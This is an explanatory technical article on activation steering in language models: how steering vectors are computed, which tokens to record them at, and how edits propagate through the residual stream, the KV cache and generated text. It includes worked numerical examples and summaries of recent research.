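# Steering vectors in long generation: the gap between where a vector is computed and where it is applied

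## What steering vectors are and why the place they come from matters

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. As the model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. Some of the information in these numbers relates to behaviour, such as whether the tone is warm or hostile, or whether a refusal is coming. A steering vector is a direction in these numbers that goes with a particular behaviour. Adding the vector while the model runs makes that behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely.

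Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave an early, simple example in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the two sets of internal numbers, and added it while the model continued another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

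*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more systematic version, called Contrastive Activation Addition, which a lot of later work builds on. It replaces the pair of words with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. The method computes the vector only at the letter that answers each question, "A" or "B", but adds it at every step as the model writes. A direction that separates two answer letters may or may not be the right one to add at the four-hundredth word of an essay.

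### From a prompt to two new tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the prompt is "The soup was" and each word is one token. The model looks up a learned list of numbers for each token and passes the three lists through a stack of layers. The four models that Raj (2026) steered in *How Far Can You Steer?* are typical of this research, with 28 or 32 layers and 3,584 or 4,096 numbers to represent each token.

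Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small neural network, the MLP, processes each token by itself. Both add their output to the numbers already there instead of replacing them. If h is the list for one token as it enters a layer, then

m = h + Attention(h and the lists of all earlier tokens)

next h = m + MLP(m)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. What one layer writes into it stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it, which is why adding a vector at a single layer can have an effect.

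Attention is how one token's activation influences another's. From each activation, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are shorter lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and every earlier one, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Because later tokens are excluded, "was" can draw on the "soup" that comes before it, but not the reverse.

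The model usually processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill. At every layer, it stores the keys and values of "The", "soup" and "was" in the KV cache. The activation of "was" at the top layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and the model picks one, say "too". Because this first generated token comes out of prefill, steering that starts only when the model processes "too" cannot change the choice of "too".

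The model now decodes one token at a time. It passes "too" through the layers. At each layer, it adds a key and a value for "too" to the cache, then compares the query for "too" with the four keys stored there. The model outputs "salty" and passes it through the layers in the same way, now with five keys to compare. As Li, Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, every decoding step reads the entire accumulated cache. The model does not recompute the entry for "too", so anything an edit put there normally stays for the rest of the answer.

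### Computing the vector and adding it

The usual way to find a steering vector is the difference in means: the average activation on examples with a behaviour, minus the average activation on examples without it. Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two answers that show the behaviour give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with an average of (4, 2). Their counterparts without the behaviour give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with an average of (1, 1). The steering vector is

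v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1)

Steering then applies the additive edit

h' = h + αv

where h is a token's activation at the chosen layer, h' is the edited activation and α is the steering strength. For a token at h = (2, 4) and a strength of 0.5, the edit gives (2, 4) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 4.5). With a strength of −1 the same token moves to (−1, 3), away from the behaviour. The remaining layers carry on from h'.

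A strength of 0.5 means little by itself, because vectors and activations differ in length across layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the scaled vector as a fraction of the typical length of an unsteered activation at that layer. In the toy example, the scaled vector is about 1.6 long and the activation about 4.5, so the fraction is roughly a third.

There is a good argument for using the difference in means. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, of all single vectors that could be added to the activations without the behaviour, this one brings them closest, in mean squared distance, to their partners with the behaviour. In the example, adding the vector (3, 1) to the activation (1, 2) gives (4, 3), which is a squared distance of 5 from its partner at (3, 1). The squared distance for the other pair is also 5, and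 any other vector would give a higher average.

But the proof covers only the pairs that were averaged to make the vector. Im and Li did not study how steering generalises to new kinds of input, and one of their experiments suggests it may generalise poorly. They took the multiple-choice questions on which a Llama chat model already favoured the answer showing the behaviour, and steered the model further towards that answer. The answer's average probability fell by 7 to 53 percentage points for all seven behaviours. In two dimensions, this is like adding v to the activation at (5, 3), which already shows the behaviour. The result is (8, 4), which is further out than any example used to make the vector.

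Subtraction also cancels only what the two groups share, so the vector keeps any differences the engineer didn't intend. As *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out, contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax and answer format as well as in the intended concept, and the vector may encode those other differences instead of the concept.

### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

The estimation site is the token position, prompt format and context from which an engineer computes a vector. The same examples yield a different vector at each layer and position, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the final vector as a choice among these candidates. The application span is the set of token positions at which the engineer adds the vector. Very often this is every generated token, which Zhu and Zhu (2026) call common practice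 in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Recent papers such as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which computes its vector at the point where generation begins and adds it at every token position, support their description. Some studies steer the prompt tokens as well as every generated token, which is known as full steering.

Panickssery and colleagues compute a vector from activations at a single token, the answer letter, but add it at every token after the prompt. This gap is much smaller in multiple-choice tests. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compute their multiple-choice vectors at the answer letter and add them one token earlier, at the opening bracket. In free text, the same vector is added at commas, names and the middles of words. Free text also has no obvious token to compute a vector from. Hundia and colleagues consider the last token before the answer,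 the last token of the answer, and an average over the whole answer.

There is some evidence that different positions need different edits. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) presents a method that learns a separate edit for each token. The average cosine similarity between edits at different tokens was only 0.294, where 1 means the same direction, as with a fixed vector, and 0 means perpendicular. Two edits were also more alike when both were in the prompt or both were in the generated text than when one was in each. These results do not prove that a uniform edit fails.

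One of the questions that Panickssery and colleagues use asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as the options. The two versions of the prompt differ only in the final letter, so the comparison is closely controlled, but it also measures the difference between the letters. They found that activations at the letter's position always separate by letter, whether or not they also separate by behaviour. If "A" were the behaviour's answer more often than "B", part of the vector would represent the letter "A".

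*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests for this kind of contamination by changing how the answer options are encoded while keeping the steering edit fixed. In late layers, the effect can follow the option's original place in the list instead of its meaning, though this varies across models and tasks. Free text has no option letters for such a vector to act on. Raj tested multiple-choice vectors on free text for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination, and found that they transfer unevenly.

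A multiple-choice question of this kind is a few dozen tokens long. According to Li and colleagues, Llama 2 could take in about 4,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 takes in 128,000. Some commercial models take in more. An activation deep in a long document depends, through attention, on everything before it. Such activations may have a different typical magnitude and a different average from those at the end of a short question, and the direction associated with a behaviour may also have moved. The proof by Im and Li doesn't cover these later activations, because none of them were in the average used to compute the vector.

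**Steered history.** An engineer could in principle close these three gaps by measuring activations on free prose, at every token, in long contexts. A fourth gap would remain because generation itself creates it. The vector is computed from an unsteered model's activations, but during generation it is applied to a model whose history has already been affected by steering.

In the soup example, the engineer might add a vector for cheerfulness at layer 13, starting at "was". The model now picks "delicious" instead of "too". At the next step, it processes a word it would not otherwise have written, and in the layers above the edit it reads cached keys and values for "was" that it computed from the edited activation. Then the engineer adds the vector again, on top of both changes. The cache held no steered positions when the engineer computed the vector, but with a 60-token prompt and steering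 only on generated tokens, they make up a seventh of the cache after 10 generated tokens and 94% of it after 1,000.

The build-up is visible in activations. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared the activations of steered text with the vector used to steer it, and found that they aligned increasingly closely at later token positions. The trend was weaker but still present after paraphrasing, so at least part of it seems to come from the text's meaning. The activations showed no such alignment with vectors that weren't used to generate the text.

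A rise like this isn't necessarily a fault, since activations should move in the cheerful direction when the text is cheerful. But it means that steering at constant strength keeps adding the vector to activations that have already moved in its direction, which resembles the case in which Im and Li found that steering did harm. Their experiment used single answer letters, so we don't know whether the same thing happens over a thousand tokens of prose. Zhu and Zhu leave open how much of the effect comes from the altered cache and how much from the altered words.

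### The practical question

A multiple-choice test can reveal very little of this, because the model writes one letter and stops. In a long answer, the effect of steering or its side effects can drift, meaning they change between the start of the text and the end. The text may lose coherence and stop being fluent, consistent or relevant to the request. It may also collapse, abruptly falling into endless repetition or ending too early. Panickssery and colleagues saw free text get worse at larger steering strengths, so they restricted the range.

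Different gaps can produce the same symptom, which makes a steered model hard to debug. If the behaviour fades after two pages, the vector may be wrong for late tokens, or the growing context may be diluting it. If the text becomes incoherent, the vector may carry some artefact of the question format, or the effects of a sound vector may have accumulated. Teacher forcing can help distinguish these causes. It runs the steered and unsteered models over the same fixed text, so any difference in their activations cannot come from different words.

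The remedies also differ. If the problem is where the vector was computed, an engineer can recompute it from free prose or longer contexts. If the vector is sound but applying it repeatedly does damage, it makes more sense to steer fewer tokens, lower the strength as the text grows, or adjust each edit to the activation it changes. So the engineer has to find out which gap is causing the harm, how it shows in the output, and which remedy would fix it without weakening the intended behaviour.

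## Choosing the tokens and prompts from which to compute the vector

Small changes in where activations are recorded can greatly affect how well the resulting vector steers. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) compares activations recorded two tokens apart, using the same prompts and method. With the earlier token, steering could make a Llama model express about 75% of the fears tested, such as a fear of marriage, up from about 10%.

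*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that an activation contains information about both the token itself and its context. The choice of token therefore matters, because subtraction cancels only what the two groups of examples share. It is worth checking what differs between the groups, apart from the behaviour, at any token being considered.

### The answer letter

In the multiple-choice format of Panickssery and colleagues, everything before the final letter cancels, which leaves the behaviour and the letter.

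Suppose that one number in the activation tracks the behaviour and another tracks the letter. Moving from the answer without the behaviour to the answer with it raises the behaviour number by 2. It also changes the letter number by 3, upwards if the behaviour's answer is "A" and downwards if it is "B". If "A" is the behaviour's answer in 80% of the questions, the average change in the letter number is

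0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.8

and the steering vector is (2, 1.8), which contains nearly as much letter as behaviour. With an even split, the letter terms cancel and the vector is (2, 0). The proof by Im and Li offers no protection here, because (2, 1.8) really is the best single shift for the lopsided set of questions.

Balancing the letters exactly is better than tossing a coin for each question. With 100 questions, coin tosses would typically leave a letter component of around 0.3 in this example. The same arithmetic applies to anything else that correlates with the behaviour in the examples, such as "Yes" answers or longer answers.

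Tan, Chanin and colleagues did balance the letters in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), but letters still affected their results. They computed vectors at the answer letter for 40 datasets, using chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. They then added each vector at the last token of new questions, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they plotted the model's preference for the behaviour's answer against the strength and fitted a line. A steep upward slope means steering works well, and a downward slope means it has the opposite effect.

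The slopes varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and in several datasets steering backfired on almost half of the questions. Some of this variation depended on which letter marked the right answer. For one behaviour the model was easier to steer when the right answer was "A", and for another when it was "B". Balancing the examples can't fix this because it changes the vector, not how readily the model moves towards each letter. An average over questions can hide the problem completely, so it makes sense to look at each question's slope.

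Those models are now old, but tests on newer ones provide some evidence that letter-based vectors capture behaviour. Raj compared these vectors with random vectors of the same length and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels that mark which answer shows the behaviour. The vectors computed with the correct labels had substantially larger effects than either control.

An engineer can also record the activation just after the answer letter. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, for vectors meant to capture whether a model treats a prompt as a test. They first used a fixed token index, but it often landed on an end-of-sequence token or on padding, the filler that makes all prompts in a batch equally long. For example, if a 40-token prompt is padded at the end to match a 52-token prompt, position 52 is filler in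 the shorter one. They switched to the closing parenthesis after the answer letter and located it separately for each model.

The parenthesis also has the advantage of being the same token whichever letter comes before it, so the letter can influence its activation only through attention. Printing the token at the chosen index for a few dozen prompts takes minutes and would catch the padding error, whatever site an engineer picks.

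### What a misaligned vector costs

Contamination is a problem because the engineer has only one strength to set for the whole vector. Suppose that a vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the right direction. Adding it moves the activation 0.6 along that direction and

√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

at right angles to it. To move a full unit in the right direction, the engineer has to raise the strength to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the sideways movement grows to 1.33. No choice of strength improves the ratio. In the letter example, an 80/20 split gives a cosine of 0.74, and it takes a split of about 94/6 to bring it down to 0.6.

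The harm from the sideways movement depends on what the model uses those directions for. It may have no visible effect, or it may change the format or language of the answer. In a long answer, full steering repeats this movement at hundreds of tokens.

For real behaviours nobody knows the right direction, so engineers can only compare vectors with one another. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) suggests that such comparisons are a weak test. It tests vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful, computed from several datasets and with several kinds of cue in the prompt. On Gemma 3 12B, three of the four cue vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, compared with roughly zero for random directions. But a vector from one dataset worked on the other datasets even though it did not align with the vectors computed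 from them. On Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets aligned moderately, but steering had little consistent effect. A low cosine between two vectors is a reason to investigate, but only a steering test can show which of them works.

### The last tokens of the prompt

Free text has no answer letter, so one option is to use the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Hundia and colleagues keep the user's question the same and change only the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question, which asks for either the behaviour or its opposite. They hypothesise that the activation at this last token reflects the model's intent, because the model hasn't written anything yet.

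Computing the vector at this site takes little compute because the model doesn't need to generate any text. The token is also the same on both sides of the comparison. The vector can still capture unintended differences, depending on how the engineer creates the contrast. If the contrast is between two system prompts, the vector can pick up the wording of the instructions. A model's activation after an instruction to flatter may also differ from its activation while it is flattering someone. Hundia and colleagues point out that earlier work on refusal compared harmful requests with harmless ones at the same position. Those requests also differ in topic.

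In chat models, the prompt usually ends with tokens from the chat template, a fixed pattern that the software wraps around each message to show who is speaking. In Llama 3.1, these final tokens are a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. All four are the same in every prompt, so the subtraction cancels what the tokens themselves contribute, and anything left in the vector must have arrived through attention.

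They are not interchangeable, however. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested all four on 512 concepts in five classes. They took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and asked the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts also had a prefix to activate the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." A supervised learning method found a vector that separated the two halves at the chosen token, and they then steered the model with it. The success rates on Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to whole percentages, were:

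| Concept class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 73% |
| Love of a place | 77% | 7% | 20% | 23% | 78% |
| Personas | 46% | 25% | 63% | 33% | 63% |
| Academic experts | 36% | 14% | 55% | 34% | 79% |
| Moods | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Average | 61% | 27% | 49% | 40% | 78% |

Earlier work on these concepts used the closing marker throughout. Vectors computed from that token work almost every time for moods but fail for most fears. Someone who tested only fears there might conclude that the model has no usable direction for them. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they computed the vector in other ways, including as a difference in means.

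**Choosing by attention.** No single token is best for every class, and the best one may differ between layers. With four tokens and 32 layers, there are 4³² combinations, far too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore choose the token at each layer by its attention to the prefix. For each prompt, they add up the attention weights from a template token to all the prefix tokens. The token's score is its highest total across the prompts, and they choose the token with the highest score. For example, if the closing marker scores 0.20 for the prefix "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" and the newline scores 0.08, they choose the closing marker over the newline at that layer.

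This raised the average success rate from 49.3% with the closing marker to 78.2%. The gain over the opening marker, the best fixed token, was smaller, about 17 percentage points, and the opening marker was still slightly better for fears. A simpler rule, picking the token whose activation changes most when the prefix is present, did less well. Davarmanesh and colleagues suspect that irrelevant effects, such as the prefix shifting every later token to a new position, can cause such changes.

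They also used attention to weight each example. The prefix about marriage is likely to affect the answer to a statement about happiness more than the answer to one about geometry, but a standard method labels both "concept present". Replacing that label with the amount of attention to the prefix raised the success rate above 90%.

Attention weights show where the model draws on the instruction, which isn't quite the same as where it represents the behaviour. The method also needs a prefix to measure attention to, and Davarmanesh and colleagues used it to choose from only four tokens. Still, they computed each vector from single template tokens, and steering worked when they added it at every token position. This is good evidence that a vector estimated at a narrow site can work when applied over a wide span, at least for concepts like these.

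Template tokens also help with the problem of indices landing on padding. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) counts template tokens before the user's message from the start of the prompt and those after it backwards from the end, so each index refers to the same token regardless of the message's length. Diffusion models fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Their activations at tokens before the message can therefore contain information about it, whereas in an ordinary language model they can't.

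### The average over a response and its last token

Another option is to give the model complete responses with and without the behaviour. Averaging the activations over all response tokens measures the behaviour as it appears in the text. According to Hundia and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did this in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which steers character traits. The activation at the last response token can include information from the whole response through attention, so it may encode whether the behaviour was present.

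Averaging activations over all the tokens in a response favours features that are present throughout. Suppose a flattering answer has 100 tokens and the flattery is in the first ten. If the activation's component along a flattery direction is higher by 2 at those ten tokens and unchanged elsewhere, the average difference is 0.2. If flattering answers are also more informal, with a difference of 0.5 at every token, the vector will contain more informality than flattery. Using only the last token avoids this dilution, but that token is often a full stop or an end marker, and its activation may mostly reflect that the text is ending.

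Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, compared vectors computed from the last token with vectors computed from the average over all tokens. The vectors pointed from English to another language and were computed from the same questions and answers in both. They gave Llama 3.1 8B worked examples in English, followed by a maths problem in the other language, and added the vector to tokens in the prompt. The model solved an average of 61.01% of the problems across 12 languages without steering, 65.87% with the all-token vectors, and 59.92% with the last-token vectors. The all-token vectors did better in 11 languages and tied in Japanese.

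In a separate test, random vectors of matching length reached 62.43%. This is above the unsteered score, probably because Kirtane and Huang choose the layer, strength and position on validation problems, so even a random vector can help a little. The last-token vectors did worse than the random ones, which Kirtane and Huang attribute to punctuation and other artefacts at the end of a sequence.

Averaging over all tokens suits language especially well, since nearly every token of a French text is French. The result may not hold for a behaviour that appears in only one sentence of a long answer, where it would make more sense to average over that sentence. Some methods compute a separate vector for each generation step, or record activations only where a reasoning model expresses doubt.

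*Disentangling Steering Vectors* tries to remove differences in vocabulary by matching individual tokens. For every token activation in the responses with the behaviour, the method finds the most similar activation in the other group of responses and subtracts it. A comma in one response might be matched with a comma in a similar clause of another. If the matching were one-to-one, the average of these differences would equal the ordinary difference in means. But several tokens can share a match while some tokens in the other group go unused, which gives more weight to the parts of the two groups that resemble each other. The closest match may also resemble the original in the behaviour itself, which would weaken the vector.

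Hundia and colleagues use a measure called d′, which takes little compute and can compare layers at any of these sites. It is the distance between the averages of the two groups along the steering vector, divided by the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4. In free text, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 90% to 100% of the improvement available from the best layer, depending on the site. A high d′ doesn't show that the vector captures only the intended difference, because an unwanted difference that separates the two groups also raises it.

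### Text the model did not write

A person or a different model often writes the example responses. This can be a problem because the model being steered then processes text it would be unlikely to produce, and its activations may partly reflect how unlikely the text is.

There is evidence that this difference is systematic. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures it for each prompt by averaging the model's activations over a reference answer and over an answer the model generated itself, then subtracting one average from the other. The paper averages these differences over prompts and uses the result as a steering vector during training, so that the reference answers are less off-distribution for the model. Using a single averaged vector would make little sense if the difference pointed in a new direction on every prompt.

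The worst design for an ordinary steering vector would be to take the examples with the behaviour from an outside writer and the examples without it from the model. The vector would then also include the whole difference between the two authors. If the behaviour contributed a component of length 2 and the change of author contributed an orthogonal component of length 1.5, the vector's cosine similarity with the behaviour's direction would be 0.8.

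If the same outside writer produces the text for both groups, most of the difference between its style and the target model's should cancel out of the vector. *VSPO* (2026) does this by having a teacher model rewrite the target model's draft answer in two ways, for example as an explanation for experts and as an elementary one. The cancellation may be incomplete, because the expert version could be much closer to the target model's usual style than the elementary one.

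Hundia and colleagues have the model write both responses under opposite system prompts, after finding that having another model edit its answers worked poorly for the behaviours they studied. They then remove the system prompt before recording the activations, so that the instruction doesn't affect the vector. This creates a milder version of the original problem, because the model might never have written the flattering response without the instruction. Keeping the system prompt would make the text less surprising to the model but bring the instruction back into the comparison. Which is worse isn't obvious and probably depends on the behaviour.

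### Whether the vector still works with other prompts

Even a clean vector may be specific to the prompts that produced it. Tan and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions by adding instructions, in the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors computed without these instructions mostly still worked on the changed prompts, though steering was weaker on average, particularly for Qwen 1.5. Across datasets, the rank correlation between how well steering worked on the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5.

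They also computed new vectors under the changed prompts. The more the instruction altered the model's unsteered behaviour, the less the new vector resembled the old one. This is inconvenient because engineers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, and transferring the vectors to free text is harder. Hundia and colleagues report that Panickssery and colleagues found only limited transfer when they tried their multiple-choice vectors on open-ended questions. Raj's uneven results for newer models also suggest that transfer is difficult. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still describes open-ended generation as understudied.

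Computing the vector from free text doesn't remove the problem, since there are many kinds of free text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) took vectors for various writing traits from one setting and used them for summaries and emails. On both models tested, second-person narration and structured headers transferred poorly, while a tweet-like style became much stronger than in the original setting. An effect that becomes stronger can be as troublesome as one that transfers poorly, because a steering strength that was right for one task may be too high for another.

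In Kirtane and Huang's experiments, it seems to have mattered that the text used to compute the vector resembled the task, but not that it had exactly the same layout. Vectors computed from general translated sentences raised the maths score only from 61.01% to 62.00%, and lowered the score on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, from 61.38% to 58.88%. Vectors computed from single questions and answers for each task raised the scores to 65.68% and 64.56%. Joining six questions together, to match the worked examples in the final prompt, made little difference. For steering long essays, this suggests starting with passages of essays, even if they are shorter than the texts the model will write.

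### Adding the vector at the position it came from

An engineer can add a vector only at the kind of token where it was computed, instead of looking for one that works everywhere. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) does this to make small models reason step by step. The method edits the KV cache once, after prefill, rather than the residual stream.

Their examples are pairs of prompts that contain worked problems. One prompt in each pair shows the reasoning and the other gives only the answers. At the last token of the prompt, usually the newline that ends the chat template, they record the keys and values at every layer and take the difference in means. This gives two vectors per layer, S_K for the keys and S_V for the values. When a new prompt comes in, the method changes the stored entry for one token:

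K' = K + c_K S_K

V' = V + c_V S_V

where c_K and c_V are separate steering strengths. The new prompt has no worked problems, so its final newline has a much lower index than the newlines in the examples. It has the same role, though, as the last token before the answer. Belitsky and colleagues call this the same logical position, and found that for most datasets the edit works best there. They think of such tokens as places where the model gathers information about the prompt.

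**The offset token.** Editing the last token's cache entry comes too late to change the first token of the answer, because prefill produces both.

Belitsky and colleagues solve this by adding one neutral token to the end of the prompt, such as a space or another newline. The order is then:

1. The model processes the original prompt and stores keys and values for its final newline.
2. The method adds the two vectors to that entry.
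3. The model processes the extra token, which draws on the edited entry through attention.
4. The model chooses the first token of its answer from the activation at the extra token.

The edit is therefore applied at the newline, where the vectors were computed, and can still influence the whole answer. Without the extra token, an engineer would have to edit an earlier position or leave the first word unsteered. Edits at earlier prompt tokens don't need the extra token because they can already influence the final one.

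Belitsky and colleagues tested the method with six small models on four reasoning benchmarks. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, the method beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and ordinary activation steering in 19. Answers also became longer, with the average on Llama 3.1 8B rising from 156 tokens to 297. A single edit can still be too strong. When they used the method to impose particular styles of reasoning without tuning the strength for each style, half of the answers in one style repeated the label "Strategy:" in a loop.

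Cache steering's advantage over activation steering may not come from the matched position, because the comparison changes several things at once. The activation-steering vectors also came from the last prompt token, but Belitsky and colleagues added them to the residual stream at every generated token. Cache steering edits keys and values at all layers, and only once. Isolating the effect of position would require making the same single edit at a different token.

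## How an edit at one token affects the tokens that follow

Suppose that the engineer in the soup example adds the cheerfulness vector only once, to the activation of "was" at layer 13. That single edit can influence the whole answer by three routes:

- **Direct route.** The edit changes the probabilities for the next token, so the model picks "delicious" instead of "too".
- **Cache route.** The edit also changes the keys and values of "was" in the layers above it, and every later token can read them.
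- **Text route.** The answer now contains the word "delicious". The model would continue differently after it even if someone erased every trace of the vector from the cache.

Zhu and Zhu distinguish the same routes when they compare steering with prompting. Full steering reopens all three at every token.

Belitsky and colleagues argue that repeated edits can compound as they spread up through the layers and forward through the text, until they damage the output. This compounding is limited because information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. An edit at layer 13 therefore can't change a later token's activation at or below that layer, except by changing which tokens are generated. Before the engineer adds the vector at the next token, the layer 13 activation there is exactly what an unsteered model would have computed from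 the same text.

The cache route's effect is also limited, because attention averages the values it reads. If steering shifts every stored value by 1 in some direction, and steered tokens receive 60% of the attention, the average shifts by 0.6. However many tokens are steered, the average can't shift by more than 1. Higher layers can amplify the shift, and altered keys can change where the attention goes, but only across the model's fixed number of layers. The text route, by contrast, forms a loop in which each new word enters at the first layer and can influence the next word, for as long as the answer continues.

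### Separating the effect of the words

Once the steered model has written different words, a simple comparison of activations mixes the effect of the vector with the effect of the words. Teacher forcing separates them. Let X be an answer that the unsteered model wrote and Y an answer that the steered model wrote. Let U(X) be the unsteered model's average activation when it reads X, and S(Y) the steered model's average activation on Y. Then

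S(Y) − U(X) = [S(Y) − U(Y)] + [U(Y) − U(X)]

The first bracket compares the two models on the same words, so it contains only the direct and cache routes. The second contains only the text route, because both of its activations come from the unsteered model. Suppose the cheerfulness component is 1 for the unsteered model on its own answer, 4 for the unsteered model on the steered answer, and 6 for the steered model on the steered answer. Steering has then raised cheerfulness by 5, with 2 from the edits and 3 from the words. The averages should cover many prompts, because the 200th word of one answer doesn't correspond to the 200th word of the other.

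An engineer can separate the direct and cache routes in a similar way. Steering every token of a fixed text except the last changes the final prediction only through the cache route, while steering only the last token changes it only through the direct route. The two effects may not add up to the effect of steering every token, because the layers aren't linear.

*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) uses teacher forcing on models that describe images. For each word of a fixed description, it measures how steering changes the negative log-likelihood, which rises as the word becomes less probable. A vector of constant strength changed this value at many background words, not just at the words for objects, where hallucinations occur. In free generation, each of these side effects could lead the model to pick a different word.

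### From the edit to the next word

A vector added after the last layer can't affect later tokens through the cache, because the model has already computed all the keys and values for the current token. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vector that improves a model's maths, with a separate run for each layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

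The vector mainly made the answer more likely to begin with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, the unsteered model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. So most of the gain came from how the model continued after that word. For a Llama model, the favoured word was "Step". When the model always chose the most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbs every later token.

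A vector added before the last layer passes through other layers before it affects the output. Sinii and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the resulting shift at each token and the average shift over all tokens. One layer after the edit, the similarity was always at least 0.8. In the Qwen model, it then declined gradually, staying above 0.3, and rose again near the last layers. The same vector can therefore have quite different effects at different tokens by the time it reaches the middle layers.

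**Subtracting the vector again.** The model might quickly turn the vector into some internal state of its own, after which it would no longer need the vector. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the layers in between respond to the vector by writing r into the residual stream, the activation changes as follows:

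after the addition: h + v

after the response: h + v + r

after the subtraction: h + r

Here h includes everything the layers would have written without steering. If r is enough to produce the behaviour, steering should still work after the subtraction.

One experiment used vectors that make a model perform a simple task, such as translating a word into Spanish, and added each one once, at the last token of the prompt. In all fourteen cases across two models, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and at layers 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. By those layers, comparison vectors in other directions had also begun to affect the answer, so the effect's survival there isn't good evidence of a task-specific state.

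These vectors were also unusually large. In the two settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations when it was doing the task and when it wasn't. Scaled to that typical length, they had almost no effect. This looks more like a sustained push through the layers than a brief signal that later computation amplifies.

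The subtraction doesn't change the keys and values that the model has already stored in the layers between the two edits. Because the answers were short, the experiment shows little about how those entries would affect hundreds of later tokens.

### What later tokens read from the cache

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it after each one. Part of the state is a letter, P or R, that depends on the order of the moves. To change what the model reads from an earlier token without changing the text, they edited the activation at one written letter so that it encoded the other letter.

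The model's next state followed the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. Blocking a single attention connection from the edited token to the later one removed 94% of the effect in the first version, while the effect in the second depended on several connections. These results are direct evidence for the cache route, although the fine-tuning had taught the model to rely on exactly these tokens.

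Belitsky and colleagues' cache steering edits only one token's stored keys and values, and it shows that the cache route can change the behaviour of ordinary models too. Editing keys seems riskier than editing values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) first tried to steer by changing both, and coherence dropped to 27% at a strength of 1. Changing only the values steered the model at full coherence. This may be because many models rotate keys by an angle that depends on position, so the difference between two keys can reflect position as well as content. Belitsky and colleagues did change keys successfully, but only at a single token.

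**Attention rerouting.** Steering can also change which earlier tokens the current one reads. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in query-space steering, which adds a vector r to the queries instead of to the residual stream. With strength λ and queries of length d, the attention score of an earlier token with key k changes by

λ (r · k) / √d

Attention weights depend only on the gaps between tokens' scores, so changing every score by the same amount leaves the weights the same. How much the gap between two tokens' scores changes depends on how r lines up with the difference between their keys.

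Suppose that a prompt gives the price of a pizza in one token with a score of 6, and 10 irrelevant tokens have a score of 0. The price gets

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10) = 98%

of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 2, it still gets 85%. But with 100 irrelevant tokens, the same change takes it from 80% to 35%.

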